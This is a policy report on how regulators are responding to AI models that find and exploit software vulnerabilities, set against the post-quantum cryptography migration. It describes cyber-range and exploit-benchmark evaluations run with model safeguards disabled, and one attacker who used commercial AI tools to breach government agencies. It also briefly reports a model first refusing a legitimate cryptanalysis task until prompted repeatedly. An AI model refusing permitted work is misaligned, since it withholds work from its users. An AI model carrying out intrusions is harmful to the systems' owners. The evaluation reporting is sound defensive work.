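# How regulators are responding to AI that finds software vulnerabilities, and what the post-quantum transition can teach them

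## How software vulnerabilities are handled, and what AI has changed

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program or device that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Every large program has some. Usually, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker, the maker writes a correction (a patch), and each organisation that runs the software installs it. Since April 2026, AI models have been finding flaws in widely used software, and writing code to attack them, faster than makers can write patches and organisations can install them. Cyber agencies, financial supervisors and lawmakers have responded with repair deadlines, inventories, duties on software makers and limits on who may use the models.

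Many of the same authorities were already overseeing the replacement of encryption that a large quantum computer could break. They manage that work with lists of what must change and schedules for changing it. Whether the same method suits AI that finds vulnerabilities depends on how long each stage of an ordinary vulnerability's life takes, and on which stages AI has shortened.

### The life of a vulnerability

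Suppose a programmer working on a video-decoding library forgets to check the length of one field in an incoming file. When the library reads a file in which that field is too long, it overwrites memory it should not touch. The library still plays videos, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years in every browser, phone and television that includes the library.

Eventually someone finds the flaw, which until recently took scarce skill. The finder might be a researcher reading the code, the maker's own security team, a criminal, an intelligence service, or a specialist running a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and waits for a crash. If the finder is an attacker who keeps quiet, the flaw is a zero-day, unknown to the maker and therefore without a fix. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research and of a decade of public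 records, cites earlier work in which zero-day attacks ran for 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw.

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details from the public for an agreed time, usually 90 days, so that the maker can release a fix first. This makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues quote one estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. AI is likely to raise that rate, because two people who run the same model on the same code have a fair chance of finding the same flaws.

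The maker, or another body authorised to issue one, then gives the flaw a CVE, a public identifier in a catalogue used worldwide. The flaw usually also gets a severity score. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that the score is closer to 10 when a flaw is easy to exploit, needs no special access and would do severe damage. A score of 9 or above counts as critical. About ten critical CVEs appeared per day from 2022 to 2025.

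Writing the patch takes months. The maker has to reproduce the fault, fix it and check that the fix breaks nothing else. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to makers and allows them 120 days. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team was quicker, with a median of 50 days for outside reports between 2020 and 2023. In one study, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes left part of the vulnerability in place.

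Users must then install the patch. Companies typically take 30 to 60 days to do this, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a post by CERT-EU, the cyber-emergency team of the EU institutions. They need the time to test the update, roll it out in stages and plan how to reverse it. A patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

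Attackers can strike at any point in this process, even after a patch is released. By comparing the old version of the video library with the new one, they can find the missing length check and attack everyone who has not updated. The US cyber agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, the KEV catalogue. Among flaws added to the list within 90 days of their CVE record, Lbath and colleagues found that the median gap between record and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022. Roughly a quarter were listed by the day the record appeared. So for the minority of flaws that attackers exploit quickly, a monthly patch cycle was already too slow before 2026.

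### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It did not release the model to the public, but offered it to selected organisations that maintain critical software, for defensive work only. According to Anthropic, as relayed by CERT-EU, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including zero-days in code decades old. It could also write exploits, the working code that turns a flaw into an attack. In a test on the JavaScript engine of the Firefox 147 browser, it produced a working exploit 181 times in several hundred attempts, while Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice. Writing exploits used to be harder than finding vulnerabilities, because the attacker has to control a program that is already malfunctioning without crashing it.

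Lbath and colleagues date the first AI agents that found, confirmed and patched real vulnerabilities without human help to 2025. They credit Mythos Preview with a later advance, expert accuracy on code that specialists and fuzzers had already searched for years. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of its findings in such code and confirmed 90.6% of them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, the model finished this range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged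 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which is built around operational technology (computers that control physical processes), but it got stuck in the ordinary office-IT section.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covered a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). It completed the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the range Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

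Both networks were easy targets. The model started with access, neither network had defensive tools or anyone monitoring it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded from the April runs that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The institute also estimates the length of task a model can complete four times out of five, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI is cautious about the estimate. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure the limit of their abilities.

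A range tests a whole intrusion, while *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests only the step from flaw to exploit. The benchmark contains 898 known vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to make the target run unauthorized code, and must retrieve a secret string from a protected location as proof. A second AI agent reviews the attempt to check that the model used the assigned flaw rather than an easier way in.

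Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898, GPT-5.5 on 120, and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. University researchers designed the benchmark, but Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials, and only an Anthropic agent judged them.

A success rate of 17% can overstate or understate what a model can do. Wang and colleagues had switched off standard defences, such as the random shuffling of a program's memory layout. When they repeated the 157 successes with those defences on, 45 still worked. But each model had only one attempt per flaw, and some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. When Mythos Preview had six hours instead of two, its number of successes was still rising at the end. In another 69 cases, it captured the secret through a different vulnerability from the one it had been given. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, though they would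 still matter to a defender.

### Later models of 2026

The spring scores were soon out of date. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploit writing, so that test can't measure any further improvement. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. This means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

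An outside test by the security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, gives a more qualified picture. It used current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found new zero-days, including one in a widely deployed database system and one in a common browser's JavaScript engine. It solved none of the hardest class of challenges, and Irregular concluded that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. "Fully hardened" is evidently a different standard from "well-protected", and most organisations meet neither.

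The question AISI left open in April got a partial answer on 1 December. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has much stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12.

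The conditions still favoured the attacker. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, automated protection ran on the machines but no person or AI responded to the intrusion, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions do less to explain the low cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, whereas in July Aldasoro and colleagues had put the cost of a full attack with Mythos Preview, on the much less secure kind of network, at $5,000 to $10,000.

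This ability also spreads beyond the companies that control access to it. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after Mythos Preview reached its first partners. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

### A mean of minus seven days

The most quoted number in this debate comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which each year estimates the mean time from the release of a patch to the first attack it has observed on the flaw. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and 5 days in 2023. *M-Trends 2026*, the latest edition, estimates it at minus seven days for 2025, meaning that the first observed attack came, on average, a week before the patch. CERT-EU cites this fall when it argues that the traditional patch cycle has broken down.

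The mean time from patch to attack can be negative because an attack on a zero-day comes before the patch and counts as a negative number. For example, if attackers hit two flaws 5 and 10 days after the patch, and two others 3 and 40 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. Yet half the attacks came after the patch, and the median is one day after it. The attack that came 40 days before the patch pulls the mean below zero.

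A mean does not show what typically happens, so the figure does not support CERT-EU's reading that exploitation "typically occurs before a patch exists". The average also leaves out flaws that nobody attacked and attacks that nobody noticed, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how likely attackers are to use a given flaw against it. The figure describes 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. AI discovery did not cause most of the fall, from 63 days to 5, which was over by 2023. As Lbath and colleagues point out, AI systems were not yet finding vulnerabilities in real software then.

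Their own measurements show no acceleration. The gap between a CVE record and its entry in CISA's list has stayed at 2 to 5 days. Public exploit code has, if anything, come later, with the median delay after the record rising from one or two days in 2020 to 2025 to five in 2026. However, CISA may not have good evidence of an attack, and so may not list it, until some time after it happens, and the 2026 figures for listed attacks cover records only up to mid-July. The interval is far shorter in demonstrations, where Mythos Preview has written browser exploits within hours of receiving a public patch.

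### How much has changed

Sceptics have considerable evidence on their side, but one of their arguments is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June, relates the argument that GPT-5.5 matched that model on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed when OpenAI released it to everyone. However, when Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on and used ordinary prompts, the filters stopped every one of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts, so the public release did not give people easy use of the model's ability to produce exploits.

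Attackers' actual behaviour is better evidence. Exploits were the most common way in for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, but they accounted for only 32% of them. Even CERT-EU, which is far from sceptical, attributes the vast majority of real breaches to familiar causes such as misconfiguration, weak authentication and known flaws that nobody had patched. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when AI models from four companies broke into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. By late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

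One earlier case supports both camps. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker used commercial AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take more than 150 gigabytes of data. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' institute for financial supervisors, notes that standard controls such as patching and changing passwords could have dealt with many of the weaknesses. But the AI tools let one person analyze reconnaissance data from hundreds of servers, which normally takes a team, and tailor exploits in hours.

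Those who think the change is large mostly accept the sceptics' facts but point to speed and volume. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in November of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him as saying this is "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers can now find and use long-tolerated flaws at scale. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 CVEs published by software makers and others from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Each one creates a little work for everyone who runs the software, even if no attacker ever tries to exploit it.

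A defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that cheaper tools can therefore shift the advantage towards attackers, even if both sides adopt them at the same pace. Defenders also have less room for error, because a bank that installs one faulty patch may stop its own payments, while an attacker can discard a hundred failed exploits.

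Attacks may now be starting to follow. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said in late November it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The agency added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new. This is compatible with the flat figures from earlier in the year, since attackers may be using AI for some of what they would otherwise have done by hand. The evidence so far supports the sceptics about methods, but an organisation with a long backlog of repairs is still exposed. The distinction between known and new flaws matters for policy because repair deadlines and inventories work against flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. An organisation facing a zero-day can only limit the damage and wait for the maker to fix it.

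Different public bodies have power over different steps. Cyber agencies such as the NCSC and CISA issue warnings and advice, and CISA can also order US civilian agencies to patch. Sector supervisors check whether the firms they oversee can withstand an attack and recover from it. Crisanto and colleagues find that financial supervisors are mostly tightening existing rules and writing few new ones for AI. Product regulators set the conditions for selling software. In the EU, these conditions come from the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began in September 2026 and which applies in full from December 2027. Legislators give these bodies their powers and decide whether AI models need a regulator.

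## The post-quantum playbook

Regulators want to replace public-key cryptography, which protects almost all internet traffic. As far as anyone knows, no quantum computer large enough to break it exists yet. The regulators' post-quantum playbook is to standardise replacements, list and rank what must change, set dates and buy only compliant products.

### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, even if others are listening. Each computer has a pair of numbers, one public and one private. The public number is easy to compute from the private one, but an ordinary computer has no practical way to do the reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, the private part is a pair of large prime numbers and the public part is their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem that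 is also easy in only one direction. Both also produce digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine and a phone check that an update came from its maker.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to solve the hard problem of factoring large numbers by searching for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the method can use the powers of 7. Dividing each power by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which repeat every four steps. The second remainder, halfway through the pattern, is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15.

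An RSA number has around 600 digits, and no ordinary computer could find the length of its repeating pattern in any useful time. A quantum computer can hold all positions in the sequence in one combined state and make them interfere so that a measurement reveals the length. A variant of this method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography.

Once two computers share a key, both use it to encrypt and decrypt the data itself with a symmetric cipher such as AES. These ciphers survive quantum attacks because they have no pattern that Shor's method can exploit. The best general quantum attack only reduces the number of guesses to its square root, which is still 2^128 for a 256-bit key. In *The CISO's guide to post-quantum mandates and migrations*, the cloud company AWS therefore tells security chiefs to correct the common belief among company boards that they will have to re-encrypt all their stored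 data.

Traffic is more exposed than storage because a spy can record it now, including the public messages with which the two computers agreed on their key. Years later, the spy can use a quantum computer to derive the private numbers from those messages, reconstruct the key and decrypt the conversation. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order issued in June, gives this risk as one of its reasons for acting. Signatures are mostly less urgent because nobody can use a machine built in 2036 to forge a signature for a login check that took place in 2026. The exceptions are devices that have the signature check built into their hardware and will still be in service when such a machine arrives.

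### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca based the decision of when to start migrating on three quantities: x, the number of years the data must stay secret; y, the number of years the migration takes; and z, the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption.

An organisation that starts today finishes in year y. The last message it sends under the old encryption goes out just before then, and must stay secret until year x + y. If the machine arrives earlier than that, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still matters. So if

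x + y > z,

the organisation is already too late to protect everything, and each further year of delay exposes another year of messages.

Suppose a hospital must keep patient data confidential for 10 years, needs 7 years to migrate, and expects that in 12 years a quantum computer will be able to break its current encryption. The confidentiality and migration periods add up to 17 years, five more than the hospital has. Messages sent before year 2 will no longer be sensitive when the computer arrives, but those sent between year 2 and year 7, when the migration finishes, will be exposed. The hospital should have started migrating five years ago. If it waits another three years, the exposed period will grow from five years to eight.

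Published estimates make the position of large organisations look worse. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memo from the White House budget office to federal agencies, Vought (2026) writes that a capable machine may appear "in the coming decade". In *Mythos-Class Frontier Models as System-Level Disruptors in Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, Campbell (2026) estimates that migration usually takes five to ten years for small organisations and twelve to fifteen or more for large ones. If a large company needs 12 years to migrate (y = 12) and the machine arrives in 10 (z = 10), the company is late even if its data need no lasting secrecy, because it will still be using breakable encryption when the machine is switched on.

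The inequality's weak point is that nobody knows z. It also treats an organisation as a single block. A foreign ministry might have diplomatic cables that must stay secret for 30 years and canteen orders that have no value to an attacker. If it moves the cables first, y for the cables might be two years instead of twelve, which is the reason to rank systems before setting dates. If z is 10, migration can't protect any cables from the past 20 years that someone has already recorded, because they will become readable while they still need to be secret.

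### From standards to purchasing

The first step took longest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public process for about ten years in which cryptographers submitted designs and attacked each other's. Some designs failed badly, including SIKE, which researchers broke in an hour on a laptop. In August 2024 NIST published three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

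ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a random spot is easy with a good description of the grid, but apparently hard with the poor description that the public gets. SLH-DSA avoids lattices, but its signatures are larger and slower to make. NIST has also picked HQC, which uses a third kind of mathematics, as a backup.

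The new algorithms have larger keys and signatures. According to Campbell, elliptic-curve keys and signatures take 32 to 96 bytes, while a common version of ML-KEM has a public key of 1,184 bytes and a comparable ML-DSA signature takes 3,309. The difference hardly affects a browser, but a military radio that sends about 256 bytes at a time must split one ML-KEM message across four or five transmissions, and its makers must write software to reassemble it. Many systems will use a hybrid of old and new algorithms for a while. In a hybrid, two computers setting up a connection perform both key exchanges and combine the results into one key, so an attacker has to break both.

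Next, an organisation compiles a cryptographic inventory, which lists where it uses the old algorithms, and ranks the entries by priority. Vought tells agencies to prioritise their high-impact systems, their designated "high value assets", and systems with data that will still be sensitive in 2030. The last criterion corresponds to Mosca's x. Equipment that can't run the new algorithms gets priority for replacement.

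The next step is to set dates. The NCSC's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* calls the UK's dates "indicative". The EU's dates come from a roadmap that member states adopted in June 2025, and the European Commission describes it as a set of recommendations to those states. Of the three, only the US dates bind the organisations that have to do the work, in this case federal agencies.

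| | Start and planning | Most important systems | Remaining systems | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Find what needs upgrading and make a plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 | Guidance, mainly for large organisations |
| EU | National transitions start by end of 2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | Recommendations to member states |
| US federal civilian agencies | Migration plans by 22 October 2026, inventories in 2026–2027 | Key establishment by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 | Executive order and budget-office memo |

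The US transition has three deadlines, which causes confusion. The 2022 policy, National Security Memorandum 10, set a single government-wide target of 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). The order of June 2026 brought the deadline for the most important systems forward to 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures. But under Vought's memo, agencies still have until 2035 for everything else, subject to risk and to what vendors can supply. Otto (2026) therefore overstates the change in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* when he writes that the deadline for completing the transition moved from 2035 to 2030.

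Other countries have chosen similar years. Australia aims to finish by 2030 and Canada by 2031 or 2035, according to *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list kept by the mobile operators' association GSMA.

Purchasing is the last step, and it reaches companies that no cyber agency can command. The June order gives US procurement officials 180 days to propose a rule requiring covered contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. New purchases for national security systems have an earlier deadline of 1 January 2027. A vendor that adds ML-KEM to keep its federal customers will usually ship it to its other customers too.

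### How far migration has got

Adoption of the post-quantum standards is much further along for key exchange than for signatures. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, found in December that most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, support ML-KEM, the key-exchange standard. The remote-login software OpenSSH supports it too, and the protocols behind Signal and iMessage use it. Software libraries are only beginning to support ML-DSA, a signature standard, and few protocols use it, though some organisations have started to sign software and certificates with it.

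Encryption is migrating faster than signatures partly because it is more urgent, since traffic recorded now could be decrypted later. It also depends on fewer organisations. A few companies make the browsers and run a large share of the servers, and when they update, their users migrate without noticing. NCSC's *Next steps in preparing for post-quantum cryptography* describes the switch for ordinary users as a software update. Changing signatures involves certificate authorities, identity cards, door locks and the start-up code of devices, which all have different owners.

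Counting systems that support ML-KEM also overstates how far migration has gone. A browser and a server use ML-KEM only if both offer it, and a company whose website uses it may still have hundreds of internal systems that don't. The figures available for 2026 count plans more often than finished migrations. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counted 162 official milestones in 24 jurisdictions by October and noted that regulators keep choosing earlier dates. Google's own target is 2029. In the US government, the inventory phase runs into 2027 and the main migration of priority systems is due between 2028 and 2030, so most of that migration has not begun.

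Earlier replacements were slow even though they involved fewer systems. AWS points out that the major browsers didn't reject SHA-1, an algorithm for fingerprinting data, until nearly twenty years after its first weakness was published.

### The argument for using it again

In *Finance survived the quantum threat by preparing early*, Azimkhon Askarov, who co-runs the payments company CONCRYT, thinks the way institutions prepared for quantum computing is the right model for dealing with AI-found flaws. Central banks, payment networks and standards bodies prepared for a threat that had not arrived, tested replacements together and published what they learned so that others could follow. One of his examples is Project Leap, a central-bank trial of quantum-resistant payment messages. Although many of the firms involved compete with each other, they treated resilience as a shared obligation. A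 business that had waited for proof of a quantum break before setting aside money would now be years behind, and Askarov expects the same of businesses that wait for a catastrophe caused by AI. He cautions that this time "the timeline is measured in months and quarters, not decades".

His title overstates what finance has achieved. Finance has not survived the quantum threat, because the quantum computer that would pose it doesn't exist yet and most of the migration lies ahead. He can point to early cooperation, though, which is useful because banks share cloud providers and open-source libraries. One bank's test of a difficult update can save the others from repeating it.

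AWS makes the more practical argument that an organisation able to change encryption algorithms on demand "can also patch against novel AI-driven exploits". Across a large company, replacing an algorithm and installing an urgent patch both require engineers to be able to update every system regularly, release a change in stages, undo it if it fails, and renew keys and certificates automatically. A budget for one therefore pays for much of the other, and security chiefs can cite the quantum deadlines when they ask for it.

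AWS sells the managed services that it recommends as the fastest way to migrate, but Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, makes a similar point and has no such services to sell. In *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Woollacott (2026) quotes him advising organisations to get a clear view of their data, assets and suppliers, which he expects to help their security more widely.

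Still, this argument applies only to installing changes. A company with excellent update systems can roll out a patch in a day, but only after the software's maker has written it, which usually takes months. In the post-quantum transition, the equivalent work was finished before the deadlines began.

### Five features the playbook relied on

Regulators could set dates ten years ahead because the quantum problem had an unusual shape:

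1. Experts knew the weakness in advance. Shor published his method thirty years before NIST published its standards, and Vought's memo can name the vulnerable algorithms in a table.
2. A tested replacement existed before anyone had to install it.
3. Organisations can list the places that need work. The search is tedious, but they know what they are looking for.
4. The work ends. A system that has moved to ML-KEM is finished, and an agency can report what share of its systems remain.
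5. Everyone had years of notice.

The features support one another. A deadline is of little use if nobody has written the fix, and the percentage of work completed is a poor measure of progress if the list doubles each year. Askarov concedes only the years of notice. AWS's argument depends on hardly any of the five features, because it concerns how fast an organisation can make a change, whatever the reason. It is therefore the safer of the two arguments, but it justifies much less of the playbook.

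### AI against the algorithms

The tested replacement looked like the most solid of the five until the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already found errors in several major cryptographic libraries, but these were programmers' mistakes in implementing sound algorithms. On 28 July the company reported weaknesses in the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results, each costing about $100,000 in computing.

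One is an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering adding to its standards. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Earlier researchers had shown that a kind of hidden symmetry in its lattice would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find one. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours. Its supervisor was not a lattice specialist and mostly advised on project management. Two copies of the model worked on the decisive idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work.

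The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. On the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a practice target, as The Hacker News notes, and the versions meant for real use remain impractical to break. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, and compactness was much of its appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the NIST process the same month, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

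The other result concerns AES, a cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key. Cryptographers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The existing attack compared intermediate results against a huge table and had to repeat part of the work for each of 256 possible values. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which will never happen, and the full ten-round cipher remains unbroken.

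At first the model refused to look for an attack, on the grounds that AES was too well studied, and its operator had to prompt it several times to keep looking for something new. It then found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Software makers face the same problem, because AI can find vulnerabilities faster than people can check them.

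The cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", unless AI undermines all of cryptography's hard problems at once (quoted in Willison, 2026). His reason was that new standards such as HAWK were still under review, so a flaw found now would do little harm. He was clearly right about HAWK, because no product used it.

NIST has finalized ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and ML-KEM is in hundreds of millions of browsers. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that attacks the kind of lattice both depend on. These lattices have a repeating structure that keeps keys small. Cryptographers had assumed that this structure gave attackers no real help, but the new algorithm exploits it.

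The threat so far lies in how an attack's running time grows with n, the size of each structured block in the lattice. Cryptographers had expected it to grow exponentially, roughly like 2^n, but the new algorithm's running time grows more like n^(log n). If n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, 2^n rises from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048, while n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, rises only from 2^100 to 2^121. However, the real formula has very large constants, and the standards keep n at 256. At that size the algorithm is much slower than previously known attacks, which were already hopeless. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations.

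The panel also thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon, but does not know whether they will reach the sizes in use. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. The panel also mentions separate, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and build on a mathematical result by OpenAI, so Anthropic is not the only laboratory whose work bears on the security of these lattices.

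No authority advised stopping the transition. The US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster, while the NCSC called for urgent action but kept its 2031 date. Ryan advised organisations that already use the new standards to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to leak data through a botched change than through the new attack. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a quantum computer would break RSA with far fewer operations than the new attack needs against ML-KEM. Even a weakened ML-KEM is therefore a large improvement on what most organisations still run.

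Campbell's preprint, written in April before any of these results, points to a weakness in the migration itself. To install the new algorithms, organisations will write and change a lot of code, such as the software that reassembles messages in the military radio. Models like Mythos Preview can speed up that work, and can also search the new code for the kind of mistakes they have already found in cryptographic libraries. Defenders can use an inventory ranked by exploitability to decide what to fix first, but an attacker who steals it can use it to choose targets. While old and new algorithms coexist, an attacker may also be able to trick two computers into choosing the old one.

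Campbell projects that AI could shorten migration to between two and four years for the most exposed systems. This is an informed guess, since no large organisation had completed a migration with such help at the time of writing. His claim that AI can't speed up the certification of government equipment or the replacement of hardware is better supported, because outside bodies control those schedules.

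Mosca's inequality assumes that messages are safe once the sender has moved to the new algorithm. If that algorithm also fails later, every recorded message that still needs to be secret becomes readable, just as under the old one. The usual remedy is cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that an administrator can change the algorithm in a settings file without waiting for new software. Agility shortens the next migration, y in the inequality, but it doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

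Hybrids can protect those messages if they combine the right algorithms. The common pairing of ML-KEM with an elliptic curve protects against an attack on ML-KEM that runs on an ordinary computer. It would not stop an improved version of Anthropic's attack, because that attack needs a quantum computer, which would also break the elliptic curve. The review group therefore encourages hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to standardise more alternatives even if they are less efficient. AWS already advises its customers to treat cryptographic migration as "a recurring operational requirement". An agency that follows this advice can still meet its 2035 date, but will have to keep its inventory and migration staff afterwards.

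## Does the surge of newly found flaws come to an end?

Regulators can set a date for the post-quantum migration because that work has an end. A dated plan for clearing software vulnerabilities makes sense only if AI tools eventually run short of flaws, or at least find them more slowly than software makers can fix them. People who work on the problem disagree about whether either will happen.

### A wave or a condition

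In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates to every kind of software they use. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, the agency blames decades of technical debt, meaning old or insecure code that organisations have left in place. AI can quickly expose flaws that might otherwise have taken years to surface. Whitehouse expects a "forced correction" of this debt in both open-source and commercial software, according to Computer Weekly.

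Both metaphors suggest an end, since a wave passes and a debt can be paid off, but the NCSC's advice doesn't depend on the surge ending. The NCSC tells organisations to start with internet-facing systems, automate updates where they can, expect more frequent patching, and accept that some old technology may no longer be viable.

Some practitioners predict that the surge will end once AI has searched existing code. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl and has to deal with bug reports himself, points out in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) that a tool can find many bugs quickly only if they are already in the code. If the tools add no bugs of their own, each sound fix leaves one fewer to find.

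People who expect the surge to continue often compare it with the year-2000 problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Jonathan Blessing, who coordinated the BBC's preparations in the Americas, spent months getting systems ready for a single night. In *Every Day is Y2K*, he writes that AI like Mythos creates an ongoing problem with no such date, because each new model will find flaws that the last one missed. Dash (2026) draws the same comparison and adds that attackers can search shared open-source code with the same kind of models as its maintainers.

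The contrast with the year-2000 problem is a good one. In the 1990s programmers knew which mistake to look for and could test a repair by setting the clock forward, and attackers gained nothing if the programmers were slow in 1997. AI finds many kinds of mistakes, so nobody can list them all in advance. The post-quantum transition is closer to the year-2000 problem, because experts know which algorithms must be replaced, though not by when. But Blessing's claim that discoveries won't slow down is a forecast based on a few weeks of results.

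Alex Gaynor, a security engineer at Anthropic, notes in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that engineers find it very hard to say how many undiscovered flaws a body of code contains, and tend to assume that the past rate of discovery will continue. Without some estimate of how many flaws are left, nobody can say that a sweep is nearly finished, or that it never will be.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

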